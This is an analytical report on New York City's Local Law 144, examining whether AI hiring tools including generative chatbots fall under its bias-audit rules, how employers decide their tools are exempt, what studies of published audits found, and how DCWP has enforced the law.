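A rejected applicant can reasonably reply that the rules define a prediction as "an expected outcome for an observation" and mention a candidate's fit only as an example. The next word in a text is also an expected outcome, and training makes the model better at predicting it. The employer's narrower reading would also have the odd result of requiring an audit for a small model trained on past hires but not for a far more capable model doing the same job. The law therefore probably covers the chatbot's ranking, though an employer could reasonably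 contest this.

The case for coverage is stronger if a vendor has trained the model further on hiring records or recruiters' ratings, because that training adjusts it specifically to assess applicants. The case is weaker if the employer writes the scoring formula itself. For example, an employer might award ten points for a license and two for each year of relevant experience, use the model only to find those facts, and have an ordinary program add up the points. People have then set the weights, and a model that only copies out dates and license numbers does much the same work as the résumé converters that the rules exempt. But if the model decides whether three years of running a café count as "relevant experience", it is classifying the applicant, and the score no longer depends only on the employer's formula.

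A five-line summary of an applicant's past jobs contains no score, tag, recommendation or ranking, so it is probably outside the law. It does not clearly fit the exemption for tools that "translate or transcribe existing text", because a summary leaves things out, but it needs no exemption if it makes no prediction or classification. A summary that describes the applicant as "strong in Python, weak in leadership" classifies her, because assigning a skill or trait counts as simplified output under the rules. A recruiter who reads only that summary relies partly on the classification and partly on the facts restated around it, and the rules provide no way to separate the two.

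Illinois has dealt with the technique problem more directly. Its amended Human Rights Act, in force since January 1, 2026, defines artificial intelligence to include generative AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal policy group. New York City employers have to apply a definition from 2023, and DCWP's slides advise them to consult experts on whether a tool's technique meets it. Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that DCWP itself "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence".

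## Can employers take their own tools out of coverage, and do they?

An employer can lawfully move a tool outside Local Law 144 by giving its output less weight, but it violates the law if it keeps relying on the output while describing it as minor. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart from the employer's website, which shows no audit or notice in either case. Researchers have shown that published audits are rare, but they haven't been able to measure how often employers wrongly treat their tools as exempt.

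### The argument from employer discretion

Critics argue that coverage under the three-part test depends on how much influence the employer gives a tool's output, which usually only the employer knows. The employer does not have to register the tool or justify deciding that the law does not apply. An employer that does not want to publish an audit can therefore decide that the law does not cover its tool.

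In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) describe employers' discretion over coverage as "near-total". They point out that two employers can use identical models but have different duties, so a person who applies to both might be protected by an audit at only one.

An employer's opinion about whether the law covers its tool does not bind DCWP or a court. In practice, though, an employer that wrongly treats its tool as exempt, whether by mistake or on purpose, is unlikely to be caught.

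Besides the cost, employers have a legal reason to avoid an audit. A published audit with low impact ratios could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer bring a discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for ignoring Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day) and note that discrimination cases can cost far more. Their figure excludes the separate penalties for failing to notify people, but DCWP would have to discover a violation before imposing any penalty.

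Wright and colleagues accept that self-assessment is normal. Employers already decide for themselves which jobs are exempt from overtime pay, for example. But an employee who is wrongly denied overtime knows her hours and duties, and she can sue. A rejected applicant may not know that software scored her, let alone how much the score counted, and Local Law 144 gives her no new right to sue.

A better reply is that an employer that really relies less on a tool has done nothing wrong. Wright and colleagues concede that the definition may encourage employers to rely less on their tools. How much applicants gain depends on the size of the change, and an employer can leave coverage by cutting a score's weight just enough to equal the interview's.

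### A search of 391 employers' websites

Wright and colleagues tested how much compliance an outsider could see. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers. They looked for an audit report and a notice as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and then emailed the employers, which turned up two audit reports the searches had missed.

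They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) had posted a notice.

The sample consisted largely of organizations that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it leaned toward professional jobs and was not typical of the city's employers. The researchers also added employers from a pilot search that summer, which had found 14 employers with audits. If all 14 were on the list of 511 from which the researchers drew their 391 at random, about 11 would have been in the sample, more than half of the 18. A sample without them would probably have produced a lower rate. On the other hand, the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

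Wright and colleagues call the missing documents "null compliance" rather than violations, because an outsider who doesn't know whether the law applied to an employer cannot tell whether the lack of an audit broke it. They list seven possible explanations, which can occur in combination. The second column of the table applies the statute and the rules to each.

| Why a search might find nothing | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
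|---|---|
| It does not use an AEDT | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has had an audit but keeps the results private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it is using the tool |
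| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place for audit results |

The critics' argument is about employers that have decided their tools are outside the law, but some of those employers will be right, so the study's figures do not measure evasion. They do not give a compliance rate either, because nobody knows how many of the 267 employers used a covered tool. The 14 audits would mean 70% compliance if 20 employers used one, but 7% if 200 did.

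The employers' replies are slightly more informative. The researchers sent 387 follow-up emails, and 23 of the 26 employers that completed the survey said Local Law 144 did not apply to them. An employer could truthfully say this if it used no hiring software or had no jobs in the city. The response rate, about 7%, is also too low for the replies to represent the whole sample.

Another employer replied that it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. Dropping the tools is the most complete way to leave coverage, and it is hard to call evasion, since no applicant in the city faces the unaudited tool. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers reconsider whether they need such tools. They have little evidence that this happens, but it does mean that a missing audit can be a sign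 that the law is working.

Some employers' public statements suggest that they misunderstand the definition. In several documents that students had taken for notices, employers said that they did not use AEDTs, or did not rely on them "solely" in hiring decisions. A tool can still be covered when an employer also considers other factors or leaves the final choice to a manager. DCWP can therefore reject the argument that human involvement alone exempts a tool, but only if it examines the employer making it.

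Some employers use their discretion to disclose more, publishing audits that the law may not require. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer stating that, in its opinion, the tool was not an AEDT. Wright and colleagues suggest that a business might publish an audit it does not have to out of caution, to gain a better reputation than its competitors, or because auditors have sold it the service. These audits do not help applicants at companies that wrongly claim an exemption, and they make compliance harder to estimate because some come from employers the law may not cover.

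### How auditors' clients judged coverage

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) gathered more direct evidence about employers' decisions by interviewing people who had advised on them. They invited 42 people and interviewed 16 between July and December 2023, including auditors, lawyers and consultants who prepare companies for audits.

Several interviewees complained that the law was too open to interpretation about which systems it covered, and one said the definition "creates huge loopholes". Another said the "first hurdle" was clients asking whether an audit was a good use of their resources. Auditors also negotiated with clients' lawyers over whether a system was covered. The paper concludes that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until "most companies considered their tools exempt".

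That conclusion rests on interviews with auditors, not a count of companies. Auditors mostly meet employers that took the law seriously enough to call them, so they are not well placed to judge what other employers decided. They also stand to gain customers from a broader law, and some of the researchers had submitted comments during the rulemaking. The interviews are still good evidence that employers argued about coverage before agreeing to an audit, which website searches could not show.

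The paper also makes two errors about the legal text. It attributes the law's failure partly to the "last-minute addition" of the words "substantially assist", but those words were already in the statute, and DCWP later defined them narrowly. It also says that the technical definition limits the law to deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), but the rules contain no such limit.

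Wright and colleagues, drawing on the same interviews, report that multiple auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to publish it. These employers had accepted that the law applied to them, and they broke it if they kept using the tool. A broader definition would not solve this problem.

The published results are consistent with this. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, the federal guidelines' rule-of-thumb threshold for possible discrimination. Auditors told the interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Employers with poor results may have kept them private or decided after seeing them that the tool was exempt. The researchers also suggest that some ratios could be mismeasured, and they cannot tell which explanation is right.

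### What published audits reveal about coverage

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues assembled a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). Their team, led by a researcher at the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They analyzed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which appeared in 44 reports posted by 31 organizations.

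Those organizations included some vendors, which have no duty to publish audits. The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500 and contrasted this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a company may use that software to store applications and schedule interviews without scoring anyone, or may not be hiring in New York City. The 2% figure confirms that published audits remained rare more than a year after enforcement began, but it doesn't show how many of the other companies were required to publish one.

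The team found no audits that covered only promotion tools. Few employers may use software to choose whom to promote, or employers may not realize that a performance score can become an AEDT when they use it for promotions. Employees might also be able to see audits that outsiders cannot, although the law requires employers to publish the results on their websites.

Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023, only 13 of which had a counterpart from 2024. They take this as a sign of mixed adherence to the yearly audit requirement. But some of the other 12 employers or vendors may have stopped using or selling the tool, or later concluded that the law did not cover it. Vendors would not have owed a second audit in any case.

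The later collection weakens the suspicion that employers publish only flattering results. In it, 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so a fair number of employers and vendors were willing to publish results that a lawyer might have advised them to withhold. This percentage is not directly comparable with the earlier study's 9 low ratios out of 386, because it counts audits, and an audit with many ratios needs only one low one to be included.

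Even a published audit reveals little about why the employer thought the law applied. It gives results by group but doesn't show how much weight the employer gave the tool's output. The results can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not determine how much came from the employer that had posted the audit. So a reader cannot tell from an audit whether another company with the same tool should have published one.

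### DCWP's enforcement record

How much employers' discretion matters depends on whether DCWP checks their decisions. For the first two years, it relied mainly on education and complaints. Mayuga, then the agency's commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that DCWP had received few complaints about the law and would keep to "an education-first approach". She also testified that the de Blasio administration had given the agency no new resources to make up for its lack of expertise. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study that month.

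A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* web page invites people to report an employer that "used an AEDT" without meeting its duties. But applicants must first know or suspect that the employer used one, and they would mainly learn this from the notice that a noncompliant employer may not have sent.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, lists inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, little proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of bias audits among the findings. It also reports that DCWP agreed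 to adopt most of the recommendations. DCI Consulting conducts bias audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

In the best-known figures from the Comptroller's audit, DCWP found one problem among 32 companies and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT services company. The post also reports two complaints in two years. It describes the comparison as a review of audits that the companies had posted, which would make it a test of how well DCWP spots defective disclosures. Companies that post audits have mostly accepted that the law applies to them. Reviewing those audits more carefully would not uncover an employer that posted nothing because it wrongly considered its tool exempt.

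DCWP's approach changed in 2026 under Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division for complex, data-driven investigations. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their AEDTs, though much of it concerns prices and subscriptions. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine gave a speech in the fall outlining a city AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws. It is unclear whether DCWP under Levine has yet brought a case that depends on the definition of an AEDT.

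DCWP may also have stronger powers than the critics assumed. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, but WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. Both can be right, because an agency may have general powers that a particular law does not mention. However, WilmerHale describes the subpoena power mainly in connection with consumer protection law.

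If DCWP can use subpoenas under Local Law 144, it could find out how employers use their tools, which only the employers know now. It could ask for the scoring formula, or for records showing whether anyone with a low score ever advanced. The agency would still have to decide which employers to investigate, with no register of tools and very few complaints to guide it. It could start with vendors' customer lists.

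Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer claims to use it. Employers with the same scoring tool would then have the same duties, but an employer would need an audit even for a score that its recruiters ignored. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a covered tool. That would make audits easier to find and check, but an employer that considered its tool exempt would still register nothing. The city could expose these exemption decisions without widening the definition by requiring employers that score applicants but consider their tools exempt to file a short statement explaining why.
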